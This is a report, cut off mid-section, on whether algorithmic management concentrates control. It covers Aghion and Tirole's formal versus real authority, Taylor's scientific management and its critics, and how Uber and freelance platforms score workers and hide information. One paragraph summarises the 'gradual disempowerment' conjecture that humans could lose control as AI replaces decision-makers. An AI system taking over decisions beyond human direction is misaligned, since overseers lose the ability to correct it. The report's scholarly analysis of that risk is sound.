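# Does algorithmic management concentrate control in organizations, and would advanced AI amplify it?

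## What algorithmic management is and what it means to concentrate control

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some or all of a manager's work: assigning and monitoring tasks, scoring workers, and rewarding or dismissing them. Delivery platforms, warehouses, shops and call centres use it. People disagree about whether it concentrates control, partly because they are thinking of different people losing it. Some mean workers who can no longer refuse a task, others mean supervisors who can no longer change a roster, and a few mean humans in general.

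The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, read driver forums and company blogs, and matched three features of the apps to three things human managers do. The program that pairs drivers with passengers assigns work, the map of areas with raised fares shows drivers where they are needed, and passenger ratings and drivers' acceptance rates replace performance reviews. With these features, a few people in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. The study's definition covers both "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support them. These devices matter because it is company policy, for example, that determines whether drivers with a low acceptance rate may lose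 their accounts.

Organizations used algorithmic management before it had that name. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) traces computerized procedures in organizations back to the mainframes of the 1950s and finds them widespread in workplaces by the 1980s. Much of what firms use now is still fairly simple. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, reports that scholars and policymakers have no agreed definition of algorithmic management, and it includes rule-based programs in its own. A rule-based program follows fixed if-then instructions (if a worker has reached 40 hours, offer the shift to the next person on the list) and does not learn. An auditor can usually trace how it reached a result. Tracing a result is harder with machine-learning systems,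 which find patterns in large amounts of data and may adjust as workers change their behaviour.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses an even broader definition in a policy brief on its survey of managers. It includes tools that only collect data on workers, and the brief lists 15 uses, from allocating work schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard. Under this definition, 90% of the US managers surveyed said their firm had at least one such tool. A high figure for algorithmic management is therefore weak evidence of how much AI a firm uses, and weaker evidence of who makes its decisions.

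### Who shapes a shift assignment

Scheduling is a good example for examining who decides, because it is ordinary. Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, cites a representative survey of Spain and Germany in which scheduling was the most common use of algorithmic management tools. Suppose a clothing chain's software gives a sales assistant the late shift on Saturday. How many people helped decide that?

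Several people can share control over a shop assistant's shifts. The assistant has some control if the chain lets staff enter the hours they can work, swap shifts or turn one down. The supervisor has some if supervisors can edit the roster, and may know, for example, that the only other person free is slow on the till. Headquarters sets the weekly wage budget and decides whether supervisors may edit anything. A system designer chooses what the program minimizes, what units of time it uses, and whether it penalizes a late finish before an early start. The designer may well work for a vendor that sells the same package to other chains, so that one company's default settings shape rosters at many employers. The owners influence the budget by appointing the executives and expecting a certain profit.

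A design choice made far from a shop can harm the people who work there, even if no store manager wanted it to. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Optimizing work schedules* (2015), a business school's summary of research by two of its professors and a co-author, describes scheduling software at the coffee chain Starbucks that planned labour in 15-minute steps. At intervals that short, even the most advanced systems are wrong at least as often as they are right. Some baristas closed a store at night and opened it again within five hours, and many learned their hours less than a week ahead. In a contrasting case from the same article, the department store chain Belk let people override the automated schedule. They did so about half the time, and gross profit rose 2% in a few months. One chain over a few months is weak evidence about profit, but the result is what we would expect if people in the stores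 knew things that the software did not.

Discretion is the freedom to choose how, when or whether to do something at work without being overruled. A shop assistant who can refuse a Saturday shift without losing other shifts has discretion over Saturday; if refusing means fewer hours next month, she has much less. Information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows things that matter to the other and does not share them. The chain's headquarters may hold sales forecasts and a score for every employee while the assistant sees only the finished roster. Headquarters can also be the side that lacks information, as when a supervisor knows which two colleagues cannot work together but has never told anyone there.

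### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. Real authority often lies with whoever holds the relevant information. A superior can always overturn a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows far less than the subordinate will usually let it stand, for fear of picking something worse.

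A store manager might receive a proposed roster of 200 shifts every Thursday and have twenty minutes to review it before it goes out. Company policy names the manager as responsible for the roster, but most weeks the manager checks a few names and signs. The manager therefore has formal authority over the roster but very little real authority.

The model in the paper shows why signing can be reasonable. Let E be the probability that the superior learns enough to judge the options, and e the probability that the subordinate does. With probability E the superior knows enough and chooses. With probability (1 − E) × e only the subordinate knows enough, and the subordinate's proposal goes through. Say the superior's favourite option is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of that. Her expected payoff is then

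E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of informing herself.

In an invented example, the manager properly studies one roster in ten (E = 0.1), the software always finds the roster that scores best on its own measure (e = 1), and that roster is worth 80% of the manager's ideal (α = 0.8). The software's proposal stands nine weeks in ten, yet the manager still gets 82% of the best possible result on average. Studying every roster would add at most 18 percentage points and might take an afternoon every week. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that increase subordinates' real authority, and a manager with 200 shifts to review in twenty minutes faces both. This reasoning fails if the software's measure differs greatly from the manager's goals, because an unread proposal could then do real damage.

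In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate is a person who prefers some projects because they are easier or better for a career. A scheduling program instead has an objective that somebody wrote into it, such as the lowest wage bill that covers forecast demand. So when the manager approves a schedule without reading it, real authority passes to the people who chose that objective and can change it, whether they work at headquarters or at the vendor. It would pass to the software itself only if there were no such people, or if they too had lost the ability to understand and correct what the program does.

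The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which protects people who work through digital platforms, applies both to systems that make significant decisions about those workers and to systems that only support such decisions. Riso and colleagues explain that this makes it harder for a company to escape the rules by having a manager nominally sign off on what the system decides.

### Older ways of controlling work

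Employers controlled work long before they had software for it, and in 1979 the economist Richard Edwards distinguished three ways they did so. Under personal control, which Edwards called simple control, a boss watches, orders and punishes workers directly. Under technical control, machinery does much of this, as when an assembly line sets the pace and keeps each worker at one spot. Bureaucratic control works through job descriptions, written rules and promotion ladders, so orders appear as company policy rather than one person's will. Each form of control has to direct the work, evaluate it, and discipline the people who do it.

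Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithmic control is distinct from technical and bureaucratic control because it can draw on more comprehensive data, respond instantly, interact with the worker and remain opaque. That seems right for a ride-hailing app, which can adjust to each worker and change from minute to minute in ways that assembly lines and rulebooks could not. It is less convincing for a rule-based scheduler that applies the company's own overtime policy, because that looks like bureaucratic control carried out faster. Kellogg and colleagues themselves treat the older forms as ideal types that overlap in practice, and algorithmic management is probably a mixture too, in proportions that vary from system to system. Algorithmic evaluation can also change who holds control. Bureaucratic evaluation relied heavily on what a supervisor saw and thought, and when customer ratings and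 activity logs replace that judgment, the supervisor loses some control as well as the worker.

### Three shifts, and how to recognize them

To concentrate control is to move real authority over many decisions into fewer hands. Algorithmic management could do this in two ways, and it could also do something else that people easily confuse with them:

1. A shift from workers to the firm: workers lose discretion or information, and the organization they work for gains it.
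2. A shift from supervisors to the centre: line and middle managers lose discretion to headquarters, system designers or software vendors.
3. A shift from humans to systems: software comes to make decisions in ways that no human in the organization effectively directs or can correct.

When an assistant or a supervisor loses a decision to headquarters, somebody at headquarters gains it. An owner who uses software to bind every store manager to one plan, for example, has more control over the company than before. The result may be unjust or inefficient, but people remain in charge of it. A union can bargain with the person who now makes the decision, a court can give them an order, and the owners can replace them. This is close to the opposite of humans losing control, though a store manager may find the two hard to tell apart. Humans lose control when decisions pass to systems that nobody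 directs. In that case no one gains the control that others lost, and bargaining with headquarters will not bring it back.

Showing that control has shifted from workers to the firm requires comparing the same job before and after the software arrived, or similar sites with and without it. The comparison must cover what a worker can refuse, swap or reorder without penalty, and what the firm knows about those decisions that the worker cannot find out. It must also assess each decision separately, because workers can control some and not others. The drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed chose when and where to drive, which many employees cannot do, but they could not choose or set preferences for particular rides and had about 15 seconds to accept each request. Lee and colleagues asked drivers with experience of taxis and similar services to compare that work with ride-hailing, but there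 were only four such drivers.

The best test of how much control supervisors keep is what happens when one of them disagrees with the software. A low rate of overrides proves little by itself, since supervisors may agree with the proposals, lack permission to change them, or have stopped reading them. A dispute at Amazon is better evidence. Business Insider reported in July 2026 that some of the company's warehouse managers kept bypassing software that recommends how to staff each area. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which retells the report, says the managers thought the program missed urgency and differences between workers, and used loopholes to add staff hours. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that an internal planning document set enforcement as the final goal for 2026. An Amazon spokesperson rejected the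 report's premise, saying that the company was testing the software in a small number of US warehouses, that the report drew on an early planning document, and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. If Amazon does block the overrides, real authority over staffing will have moved to the centre, but managers keep much of that authority as long as they can get round the software.

The claim that control has shifted from humans to systems needs the strictest test. Wood sorts algorithmic management by how much of a role it leaves human managers. In "conditional" systems managers step in when the system prompts them, "high" systems run without needing them, and in "full" systems they cannot intervene. Most known cases are conditional, and ride-hailing platforms are rare examples of "high". But even with a "full" system, headquarters may have locked its managers out while its engineers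 can still rewrite the program. A driver may find no human to appeal to even though humans are still in charge. A case would pass the test for a shift in control if the people with formal authority over a system learned of a bad result, tried to change it and failed, or if nobody in the organization or at its vendor could say what the system was optimizing. In the OECD's survey, 28% of managers using these tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% reported trouble following the tools' logic. These are possible warning signs, but someone else in the company might still understand the system and be able to correct it.

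Moving control from supervisors to headquarters could lead to moving it from people to software. Supervisors who can edit a roster also catch its mistakes. If headquarters locks them out, it takes on thousands of decisions that it has no time to study, and by Aghion and Tirole's logic it will approve most of them unread. That is a conjecture about organizations. Jan Kulveit and co-authors made a larger one in 2025 about gradual disempowerment, in which humans would lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaced people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Workplaces would bear this out only if people no longer made the decisions at all, which goes further than moving decisions up a hierarchy.

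## Scientific management and the transfer of shop-floor knowledge to planners

Scientific management is a system for studying, timing and prescribing tasks from a planning department. The American engineer Frederick Taylor developed it in steelworks and machine shops from the 1880s. Because he and his followers practiced it openly, with stopwatches, paper and clerks, it is a good historical test of whether a firm can collect what its workers know and then direct the work from an office.

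According to Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, the machinists ran the shop when he became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. They had agreed on a pace for every machine, about a third of what he considered a good day's work, and they told each newcomer how much to do. Taylor had formal authority over the lathes, but the machinists had most of the real authority because they knew better than their employer how fast a job could go. He fought them for about three years with fines, dismissals and lower piece rates (the price per finished part). Output rose, doubling on many machines. But when friends among the men asked whether producing more would be good for them, he admitted that in their place he would resist too, because under piecework they would end up working harder for the same wages.

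Taylor called deliberate slow working "soldiering", and he thought workers did most of it to keep employers from learning how fast the work could go. He also estimated that the men under him had ten times his own knowledge and skill combined. He wanted managers to measure the work directly, so that they would depend less on what workers chose to reveal.

### From watching a job to prescribing it

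For an ordinary manual job, Taylor's investigator finds 10 or 15 people who are especially good at it, preferably at different firms. He splits their work into elementary motions and times each one with a stopwatch. Then he discards the slow and useless motions and combines the quickest into a single series. Every worker has to learn this series, and it stays the standard until someone finds a quicker one.

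The planning department wrote out each worker's task at least a day ahead, with the method and the time allowed. Taylor's *Shop Management* (1911), which began as a 1903 paper for engineers, describes the instruction card for a machine shop. The card specified where the machinist should start each cut, how deep to make it, how fast to run the machine and when to be finished. A worker who did the task properly and on time earned 30% to 100% more than the usual wage.

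A standard built this way can be faster than anyone the investigator watched. Suppose one worker takes 4 seconds to pick up a part and 8 to fit it, while another takes 7 and 5. Each needs 12 seconds, but the two quickest motions add up to 9. Somebody may be able to do the job in 9 seconds, or the second worker may fit the part quickly because she picked it up carefully. We can't tell which from the stopwatch alone. Planners also had to decide how much time to add for rest and interruptions, so the result involved more judgement than the word "scientific" suggests.

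Taylor's shovelling experiments show how a small finding could take several decisions away from a labourer. At Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania, where Taylor was a consultant from 1898 to 1901, the yard labourers had owned their shovels, and a man might lift 30 pounds of ore or less than 4 pounds of light coal with the same one. Taylor reports that a good shoveller in his experiments moved the most in a day with about 21 pounds on the shovel. The company then bought eight to ten kinds of shovel and issued the right one for each material. Every morning a labourer collected two slips of paper. One listed the tools he should fetch and where he should start, and the other recorded his work and earnings from the day before, on yellow paper if he had missed his task. Men who kept getting yellow slips had to move to other work, a threat familiar to workers on modern warehouse quotas. Clerks with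 maps directed about 600 labourers around a yard two miles long, and the foremen who used to keep those men in gangs had less to decide.

Some of what management learned was knowledge the workers had never had. Taylor and his colleagues spent about 26 years finding out how twelve variables, such as the hardness of the steel and the shape of the tool, affect the best speed for cutting metal. They recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, at a cost of $150,000 to $200,000. A mathematician needed two to six hours to get one answer from the resulting formulae, so the team built a slide rule that gave it in under half a minute.

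Taylor's team tried its methods in a factory where a good mechanic had run the same machine for ten to twelve years. With slide rules, new pulleys and reshaped tools, they did his jobs between two and a half and nine times as fast. These are Taylor's own figures, but the mechanic probably could not have achieved this alone, since he had no authority to change the pulleys and no 800,000 pounds of steel to cut up in experiments. Management therefore codified what workers knew, turning it into records and rules, and also did research that no machinist could afford.

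### The pig-iron story

In Taylor's most famous case, about 75 men at Bethlehem carried 92-pound bars of pig iron by hand up a plank and into railway cars. In Taylor's telling, each man loaded about 12.5 long tons (of 2,240 pounds) a day for $1.15. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked a labourer he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and sit down. Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on the first day and kept to that pace for three years. Only about one in eight of the gang was strong enough to do the same.

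On these numbers, output rose by 280% and pay by about 60%, so the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. Schmidt also lost control over when to rest, which even a closely supervised labourer usually keeps. Taylor justified this with a "law" that a man can carry a 92-pound load for only about 43% of the day, and with the claim that anyone suited to such work was too stupid to understand the law.

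To defend the figure, Taylor describes a ten-hour day in which a man carries 1,156 pigs of iron and is under load 42% of the time, which allows 0.218 minutes of carrying per pig. At his stated walking speed, the 36 feet to the car takes 0.216 minutes, leaving only about a tenth of a second to pick the iron up and put it down. He adds, however, that many of the men ran once they reached the plank.

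Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni used the original 1899 report by two of Taylor's assistants to show, in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), that his version of the pig-iron story was unreliable. The target came from timing a hand-picked gang as it filled a car at full speed, scaling that rate up to a whole day and subtracting about 40% for rest and delays. Wrege and Hodgetts, relying almost entirely on primary sources, also found the story erroneous in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000).

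Wrege and Stotka (1978), in *Cooke Creates a Classic*, found that Taylor took much of the text of *Principles* from an unpublished book by his associate Morris Cooke. A *Letter to the Editor* on how that book came about says that Cooke took the pig-iron and shovelling stories from Taylor's talks and elaborated them "in the manner of a reporter adding color to a dull story".

So the case is poor evidence that a planner with a stopwatch could nearly quadruple a labourer's output. It is much better evidence that Taylor was offering employers a worker who did as he was told "from morning till night". His techniques can still be sound. Locke (1982), in *The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor*, judged most of the major criticisms of Taylor unjustified and pointed out that managers had generally accepted time study, standard methods and rest pauses. But Locke mainly defends the efficiency of Taylor's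 methods, and an efficient method can still leave the person using it with less to decide.

### Eight bosses in place of one

Taylor wanted to take as much away from foremen as from workers. The old gang boss read the drawings, chose the tools, planned the order of jobs, checked quality, set piece rates and disciplined the men. Taylor thought anyone who could do all of this well should be running the whole works. His solution, functional foremanship, split the job among eight people. Four worked from the planning room, where one set the order and route of jobs, one wrote the instruction cards, one tracked time and costs, and one handled discipline. The other four worked on the shop floor, where they oversaw setup, machine speed, quality and repairs.

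Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop", and he meant the foremen's as well as the machinists'. The bosses who stayed on the floor taught and enforced what the planning room had decided. Taylor could train one of them in six to eighteen months, whereas an old-style boss took years, so the new ones must have been easier to replace. He wanted the planning department to run the daily routine so completely that the manager and superintendent could go away for a month without anyone noticing. He expected other managers to object, so when he reorganized a works, he usually introduced five or six of the eight roles quietly and explained the principle once they were running.

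There is fairly good historical evidence that scientific management shifted control from supervisors to the centre. In *A Mental Revolution*, Nelson (1992) reviewed firms' surviving records of its effects on factory work and concluded that much of the foremen's authority passed to higher managers and their staff. He also found that fewer decisions depended on personal judgement and bias. Workers may have welcomed that, since a foreman with wide discretion could play favourites.

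Taylor acknowledged that planners cost money. He argued that successful companies employed more people who did not work with their hands, about one for every six or seven who did, while a badly managed competitor had one for every eleven. His comparison covered only four firms, too few to prove much, but it indicates how large a non-manual staff he was asking owners to pay for.

Taylor uses his figures for the Bethlehem yard to argue that the planners paid for themselves. He says that the number of labourers fell from between 400 and 600 to about 140, that each moved 59 tons a day instead of 16, and that the cost per ton fell from 7.2 cents to 3.3 cents, including every clerk, foreman and time-study man. But at $1.88 a day for moving 59 tons, the labourers' wages alone come to nearly 3.2 cents a ton. Across the whole yard, that leaves roughly $10 a day, about what five labourers earned, to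 pay for the entire office, the tool room and all the supervisors, so either the staff was tiny or Taylor left some of it out.

Other employers thought the system was expensive. In 1907 a subordinate of the French carmaker Louis Renault set up a planning department, time study and instruction cards in two shops. Production soon doubled, but, as Nelson recounts, Renault refused to extend the scheme because of the cost. A few years later he introduced time studies abruptly, and his workers went on strike. At the American tyre maker Firestone in 1913, an employee with no experience of time study spent a day timing tyre workers and concluded that their piece rates were too high. Managers cut the rates, and a strike followed there too. Timing workers to make them go faster was much cheaper than setting up the planning department that was supposed to make faster work possible.

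### Braverman's three principles and the replies to them

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) makes the best-known argument that scientific management stripped workers of control. Braverman found three principles in Taylor's writing. Management first gathers up workers' craft knowledge so that production no longer depends on their skills. It then separates conception from execution, so that planning happens in an office and workers only carry out the plans. Finally, it uses its monopoly over this knowledge to control each step of the work. In this report's terms, the first principle concerns information and the second concerns discretion. A firm that has taken both from its workers has real authority over how they do the job.

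This reading of Taylor is hard to fault. Taylor lists among managers' new duties "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workmen used to possess. He also wanted lower-paid men to run the machines. By the time he left Bethlehem, about 95% of the workers he had put on bonus at the roughing machines, which make the first heavy cuts, were former labourers rather than trained machinists. Only about 25% were former labourers on the finishing machines, where accuracy matters more, so even at Bethlehem, his showcase, the transfer had gone much further on the cruder work.

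Historians have mostly objected that firms did not do what Taylor wrote. Nelson complains that Braverman and similar critics argued from the text of *Principles* and not from what happened in the 181 factories where Taylor's associates introduced the system between 1901 and 1915. The associates spent most of their time on machines, materials, schedules and cost records. In a third of the factories, these changes caused so much controversy that nobody carried out time and motion studies. At least half of the employees did their own work as before, though they might have had fewer delays or a less powerful foreman. Nelson also concludes that the skill required in production did not change, although the most skilled workers lost some of the managerial work they had done informally.

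I find this convincing against the claim that Taylor's system deskilled American industry in his lifetime, but less so against the claim about its effect on the people who worked under it. Nelson agrees that individual workers had less discretion where managers used time studies to set schedules or piece rates, and less still in the small minority of plants that used instruction cards. Braverman's account may fit offices better than factories, because office reorganizers focused on individual employees earlier and more closely.

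Andrew Friedman raised a different objection in *Industry and Labour* (1977), arguing that employers do not always want this much control. They can also use what he called responsible autonomy, giving workers status, lighter supervision and some room to adapt in the hope that they will use it for the firm's benefit. Friedman expected firms to treat skilled, well-organized or hard-to-replace workers this way and to keep direct control over the rest. If he is right, a firm might centralize control in one department while loosening it in another, and a study of either one alone would misrepresent the firm.

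Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) is based on about ten months he spent as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago in the mid-1970s. It argues that operators worked as hard as they did because they treated the piece-rate targets as a game, which they called "making out", and came to accept its rules by playing it. They stopped reporting output at about 140% of the target, because a higher number might have led management to raise it, and they kept finished parts back for bad days. Taylor had described the same behaviour at Midvale in the 1880s. Some ninety years later, the Chicago plant employed time-study engineers, but its managers still did not know how fast the operators could work.

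### Watertown, Congress and Hoxie

In *Principles*, published in 1911, Taylor boasted that in thirty years no one working in accordance with his system had gone on strike. The claim was difficult to disprove because he blamed any strikes on employers who had departed from his principles. In August of that year, moulders walked out of the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory near Boston, after a time-study man began timing work in the foundry. Carl Barth, who had been introducing the system there, was a close associate of Taylor's and had helped develop the metal-cutting slide rule, so a careless imitator was not to blame. The strike lasted about a week. Nelson attributes it to the prospect that management would use time study to cut rates. Taylor himself had told his friends at Midvale to expect rate cuts under piecework.

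The House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate, and Taylor testified before it in January 1912. The committee did not call for a law, but the unions kept pressing for one, and in 1915 Congress added conditions to military spending bills that barred the army and navy from using the money for stopwatch studies of their employees or for bonuses on top of regular wages. Congress kept renewing such limits until 1949. They applied only to government work, so private employers could still time their workers.

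Also in 1915, the economist Robert Hoxie published an investigation for the US Commission on Industrial Relations. He visited 35 shops with one adviser from management and another from the unions, and found none that followed Taylor's system in full. Hoxie concluded that time study relied heavily on the judgement of the person holding the watch, who chose which workers to time and how much to allow for fatigue, so employers could not present its results as facts beyond bargaining. He shared the unions' worry that management was collecting craft knowledge and handing it back to workers in small pieces. His report therefore supports Braverman on the direction of the change and Nelson on how incomplete it was.

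Much of the unions' hostility faded after Taylor's death in 1915, once his followers had formally endorsed collective bargaining. That was possible because workers knew who had made the decisions. At Watertown, workers who disliked the time limits objected to the man who set them, struck against the officers who had hired him, and wrote to Congress. Scientific management moved control from some people to others, and nothing in its history looks like a shift of control from people to systems.

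Scientific management did not give employers complete control over their workers either. Nelson notes that managers at the Link-Belt Company, one of Taylor's original demonstration firms, kept using labour spies, blacklists and arbitrary dismissals against unions for as long as the law allowed.

### Machine tools that still needed machinists

After the Second World War, engineers found a way to give instructions directly to the machine instead of on a card to the operator. A numerically controlled machine tool follows coded instructions, at first on punched tape, that a programmer has written in an office. In principle, the operator only has to load the metal and watch. David Noble's history of these machines, *Forces of Production* (1984), pays particular attention to a rival design called record-playback. In that system, the program still came from the skill of a machinist, who made the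 first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then replayed them to make copies.

Industry largely dropped record-playback. Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force, which funded much of the development of numerical control, preferred a technology that took programming off the shop floor. His evidence on motives is open to dispute. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with shapes that were very hard to cut by hand, and record-playback could only reproduce movements that a machinist was able to make.

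Noble is more persuasive about what happened once the machines arrived. Programs had mistakes, cutting tools wore down, and castings varied in hardness and size. Somebody had to notice a change in the sound of the cut and slow the machine before it ruined an expensive part. Operators who felt badly treated could do only what their job description said and let the tape run. General Electric had so much trouble with these machines at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that in 1968 it began an experiment that gave operators more responsibility for running them. Managers later ended it because, Noble believed, they feared losing control of the shop. By then they had found that a plan made in an office was not enough to run the machines well.

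Two things kept knowledge on the shop floor in all these cases. First, workers had good reasons to keep quiet. Better measurement helps an employer with this, but only partly. Taylor paid the labourers in his fatigue experiments double wages and still threatened to dismiss them if he caught them slowing down. Second, some knowledge was tacit, meaning that workers could not easily write it down or hand it over. A machinist may hear that a tool is going dull without being able to explain how. Nobody can know that today's casting is too hard until it arrives, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planners would always lack this kind of local knowledge.

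If the same pattern holds for software, cheaper recording and planning should remove much of the expense that deterred Renault. We should expect firms to centralize most where tasks repeat and records capture most of what matters, as in moving goods around a yard, and less where materials, customers or conditions keep changing. We should also expect supervisors to lose discretion even where the work itself hardly changes, as happened in the factories Nelson studied.

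## How platforms direct and score workers and withhold information

Taylor needed clerks and slips of paper to direct the labourers in a single yard. A ride-hailing company can direct many thousands of drivers through their phones, which also send it each driver's location and data on how each trip went. Because the company designs the app, it can collect this information while telling drivers very little about the next job.

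Two early studies of American drivers describe how this worked. One is the interview study by Lee and colleagues. The other is Rosenblat and Stark's *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), which draws on about 1,350 items collected over nine months from five online forums for Uber drivers, and on interviews with seven drivers. Rosenblat and Stark warn that forum posters may have stronger opinions, or more problems, than other drivers. Neither study can show how common a complaint was. Both are better evidence of what the apps did, because thousands of drivers used the same software. Uber has since changed some of that software, including how it sets pay.

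### One Uber ride in 2015

When a driver in Savannah, Georgia, opened the Uber app in September 2015, the phone reported the car's position, and Uber compared the supply of drivers in each area with the demand for rides. Where demand was too high, Uber temporarily raised fares, which it called surge pricing, and shaded the area on the driver's map. The driver could not tell how long the higher fare would last, and it might be gone by the time the driver arrived because other drivers had followed the same map. A driver in an area marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request at 1.5 times, since the rate depended on where the passenger was. More than half of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed did not let surge prices influence them.

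Uber said that it sent each ride request to the closest driver, although Lee and colleagues learned that ratings and time spent logged in could also matter. The driver had about 15 seconds to accept, and saw the passenger's name, photograph, rating and pick-up point but not the destination or the fare. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that there is one good reason to hide the destination, because drivers who know it may refuse to take people to certain places. But drivers need it to work out whether a trip is worth taking. The minimum fare in Savannah was $5. Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20% of the other $4, so the shortest trips paid the driver $3.20 at most, before fuel, even if the passenger was 15 minutes away.

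Drivers refused a ride by letting the 15 seconds run out. Each refusal lowered their acceptance rate, which Uber required them to keep high, for example at 80% or 90%. Uber counted cancellations after acceptance separately, and drivers in San Francisco had to keep their cancellation rate to about 5%. Drivers who missed these targets risked deactivation, the suspension or closure of their accounts. Some women drivers refused male passengers without photographs at night for their own safety, and these refusals lowered their acceptance rates as much as any other.

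During the trip, the driver's phone recorded the route, and Uber analysed braking and acceleration for signs of erratic driving. One of the drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed liked the tracking because it stopped drivers from taking passengers on long detours. But drivers often needed their own records in pay disputes. One driver near Austin, Texas, lost about half the pay for a trip after a passenger complained about the route. He got it back by sending Uber dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn.

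After each trip, the passenger gave the driver one to five stars. The app had no separate rating for Uber itself, so a passenger annoyed by a traffic jam or a surge fare could only mark down the driver. Uber averaged the last 500 rated trips and typically expected about 4.6, but some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on their last 25 or 50. Drivers could see their average but could rarely get an unfair rating removed. If they asked why their average had fallen, they usually got a standard reply from a support worker who had no authority to negotiate. When they tried to log off, they might see a message that demand was very high and a prompt to confirm.

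Knowing more of the rules gave drivers more control. One driver in Lee and colleagues' study learned that Lyft searched a wider area the longer a driver waited, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant pick-ups. Drivers who did not know this either took unprofitable trips or refused them and lowered their acceptance rate. Some drivers who wanted a break without losing a promotional hourly payment parked among other drivers' cars, where requests were likely to go to someone else.

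One man in the same study also drove a taxi, and he preferred the taxi company's system, which listed every request and let him choose. He knew, for example, which areas produced airport trips on Thursday afternoons. The ride-hailing apps made that choice for him. Most of the other drivers were satisfied with how much control they had over assignments. Lee and colleagues suggest that flexible hours may have made up for the lack of choice, or that the drivers may never have used a system that offered more choice. Nineteen of the 21 drove part time, which probably made it easier for flexible hours to compensate.

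### Six functions, in and out of the car

Kellogg and colleagues reviewed research on many kinds of work and found six ways in which employers use algorithms to control workers. Two of them direct the work. The first, restricting, limits what workers can see or do, as when Uber hid the destination. Jarrahi and colleagues found that the freelance platform Upwork automatically reminded workers not to take work elsewhere if they typed "Skype" or "phone" in a chat with a client. The second, recommending, steers workers towards a choice the employer prefers. Pachidi and colleagues studied a telecommunications company where a machine-learning system recommended to salespeople how to sell and to whom. The salespeople could not see the reasons and often disagreed, so they only pretended to follow the advice. The company eventually fired many of them. A recommendation can evidently constrain workers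 about as much as a rule if the employer is willing to punish people who ignore it.

Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating their work. Levy described systems in trucking that record a driver's speed, location, braking, idling time and fuel use. Lix and Valentine studied a company that combined the opinions of managers, colleagues and clients with data on budgets and deadlines to give each contractor a single "kharma" score. Contractors with higher scores had better access to new projects, so a low score could be harder to improve.

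Platforms discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who kept submitting proposals without winning any work, according to Jarrahi and colleagues. No supervisor had to decide to remove a particular person. Rewards can influence workers by being uncertain as well as by being generous. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small online tasks, Lehdonvirta found that most tasks paid the equivalent of $1 to $2 an hour but a few paid as much as $10 to $20. Workers could turn down modest pay and gamble on getting a better-paid task, but those disappeared quickly.

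Social Europe's *Algorithmic control* (2021) reports that the review covered more than 1,100 articles. Even so, a list of techniques employers can use is little evidence of how often they use them. Employers can also choose how to control workers. Lehdonvirta compared three platforms that offered similar small tasks and found that they controlled their workers quite differently. Mechanical Turk let workers compete freely, which meant they had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory ran more like an assembly line and controlled how fast people worked, but its workers could choose their hours more freely, so a worker might reasonably prefer either platform.

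### When a platform hid its scoring rules

Rahman's research on a platform for skilled freelancers compares similar work before and after a change in the platform's software. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people, reading archives and observing the platform as a registered user. The platform originally used a star rating, but Rahman explains in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) that nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the ratings no longer helped clients choose. The platform replaced them with a score whose formula it kept secret.

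Some freelancers then saw their score rise after finishing a project, others saw it fall although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and others saw no change. Even the most successful could not work out the rules. Those who thought they had found a pattern had trouble confirming it, because the formula had changed or other freelancers' scores didn't fit it. Freelancers had no way to appeal.

The platform had a real problem to solve, and publishing a formula helps people game it. But that better explains the secrecy than the lack of an appeal, because the platform could check whether one client's score was a mistake, or tell a freelancer which project had lowered the total, without revealing how it weighted everything else.

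Freelancers' reactions depended on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had dropped. Some experimented with ways to raise their score, while others used the platform less to protect it. Freelancers who relied on the platform and had lost points tried to persuade clients to deal with them directly, although the platform could suspend them for it. The platform earned nothing from work that moved elsewhere, so its secrecy also cost it money.

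A worker in Taylor's shops who received a yellow slip knew which task he had missed. The freelancers knew less than he did about what was expected of them, and less than they had known under the old system, while the platform's managers still knew the formula and could change it. This is good evidence that control shifted from workers to the firm, although it comes from a single platform.

### From a fixed commission to individual offers

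In many cities, Uber now shows drivers the pay and an approximate destination before they accept a trip. This gives them much of the information that drivers lacked when Rosenblat and Stark studied them. But Uber has also made it harder for drivers to see how it calculates their pay.

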